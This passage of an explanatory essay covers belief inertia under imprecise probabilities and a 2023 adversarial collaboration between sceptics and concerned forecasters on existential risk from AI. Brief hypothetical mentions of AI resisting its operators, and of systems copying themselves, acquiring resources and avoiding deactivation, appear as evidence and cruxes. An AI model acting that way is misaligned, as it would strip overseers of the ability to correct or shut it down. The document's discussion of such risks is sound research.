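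Vallinder describes a more general problem called *belief inertia*, in which no amount of evidence narrows the range. Suppose you are about to flip a coin of unknown bias, and your set of priors includes every possible opinion about how biased it might be. After 1,000 flips and 500 heads, most people would put the chance of heads on the next flip close to one half. Every prior moves in that direction, but some were so firm that they barely move. For any probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set still assigns that probability to heads on the next flip.

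Vallinder proves that starting with a narrower range isn't enough to solve the problem. Even if every prior puts the chance of heads on the first flip between 10% and 90%, one of them might be as firm as if it were based on 10 million earlier flips, 8 million of them heads. That prior starts at 80%, and the 500 heads in 1,000 flips lower it only to 79.997%. Limiting firmness would help, because if no prior carried more weight than ten earlier flips, the same 1,000 flips would shrink the range to between 49.6% and 50.4%.

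People can hold firm opinions about AI risk without ignoring the evidence, because their theories can make that evidence nearly irrelevant. A pessimist who thinks the danger begins only with superintelligence will learn little from ten safe years with weaker systems. Similarly, a program that seems to resist its operators will do little to change the mind of an optimist who thinks software can't have motives.

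James Joyce, who wants people to keep every probability that their evidence does not exclude, accepts belief inertia for the coin. He thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no view about how the flips should change their opinion. Vallinder argues that Joyce's position makes nearly all beliefs inert. Before people have any evidence, they would have to allow almost every prior. Learning the objective chance of an event would narrow their range of probabilities, but people seldom learn such chances outside games and laboratories. Deferring to an expert would also narrow it, but they would start with no settled opinion about who the experts are. They would end up with the widest possible range for every claim that their evidence did not logically prove or refute.

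Anyone who admits every estimate of AI risk because the evidence excludes none of them could not, by the same standard, rely on expert surveys to narrow the range later. Vallinder adds that a person whose precise estimate goes beyond the evidence can't count as an expert. Most published estimates of extinction probably go beyond the evidence in this way.

Vallinder thinks two solutions are promising. One is to accept that people choose their initial set of priors partly by judgement. The other is to add weights or degrees of confidence to the priors, as Gärdenfors, Sahlin and Hill do, so that evidence can change how much a prior counts even if the range stays the same.

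He also considers discarding any prior that gave too low a probability to what then happened. Suppose forecasters agree that ten years without a serious accident has a 5% chance if AI is fatal and a 90% chance if it is benign. A forecaster who is 99% sure AI is fatal would then give such a decade about a 6% chance. If it happened, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to about 85%, but a rule that discarded every prior that gave the outcome less than a 10% chance would discard theirs.

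One problem is that the order in which we learn the evidence can then determine whether we discard a prior. Suppose a prior gives event A a 50% chance, event B a 20% chance, and both together a 4% chance. If we learn of A first, the prior then gives B an 8% chance, which is too low, so we discard the prior. If we learn of B first, the prior then gives A a 20% chance, and we keep it. The procedure can also discard every prior in the set.

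Other philosophers think belief inertia doesn't rule out imprecise probabilities. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not arise for a large class of them. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve it with rules that apply to the set as a whole. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* uses a system developed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which Bayesian updating is a special case, and finds that this system avoids inertia in a broad range of circumstances.

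Belief inertia can also make a person's opinion depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after they received the evidence, a problem Xu (2025) points out in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*. This could easily happen with AI, because people are still thinking of new ways for things to go wrong.

### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

People don't usually update by applying Bayes' rule to a list of agreed evidence, so whether they can reach agreement by arguing is partly an empirical question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in one test, the XPT, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Some readers thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments, or had not heard them from people who could explain them well.

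The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers found the 11 concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for researchers who knew the subject, including AI safety researchers.

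Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, each trying to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts, most of which would be resolved by 2030. They were forecasting an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues report the forecasts from before and after the project.

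| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the start, the median concerned participant gave odds of a catastrophe about 333 times as high as the median sceptic's. By the end, that ratio had fallen to about 208. Evidence that both groups read in the same way would have left the ratio unchanged, so they did come slightly closer together. But GPT-4 had just come out and governments were beginning to respond, and several participants said these events, rather than the debate, had changed their forecasts.

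Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project also couldn't run an experiment to decide who was right about 2100.

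Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The one that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

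It would be hard for any single question to do much better, because a person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that their forecast will rise to 1%. If they thought the chance was higher, their forecast should already be above 0.1%. A surprising answer could still change a forecast a lot.

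The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. The sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of harmful behaviour by AI and from progress in lethal technologies, while the concerned participants would learn more from whether research into making AI systems safe succeeds. Both would also learn a lot from whether people they trusted had changed their minds. Those people might have seen new evidence, but the participants might also just tend to follow their peers, in which case later agreement within a group would be weak evidence that it was right.

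Both sides thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

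Part of the disagreement is about timing. If the sceptics are right that the danger is centuries away, humanity has time to learn more before it has to choose between the three policies.

Another part of the disagreement is about whether AI could kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. The gap is still large, but the ratio is much smaller than for existential catastrophe. The sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill people in every remote place, and that society would probably respond to the danger in time.

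These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with identical priors, and their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, those probabilities must be the same. The participants knew each other's forecasts, so different priors may partly explain their disagreement. The proof doesn't show whose prior was better.

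Different estimates need not lead to different policies. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth adopting at the sceptics' final median of 0.12% as long as its downsides are no worse than a 0.012% chance of extinction. At the concerned group's final median of 20%, that limit rises to a 2% chance, so the medians lead to different decisions only when the downsides fall between the two limits. But several sceptics thought their own low estimates were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.
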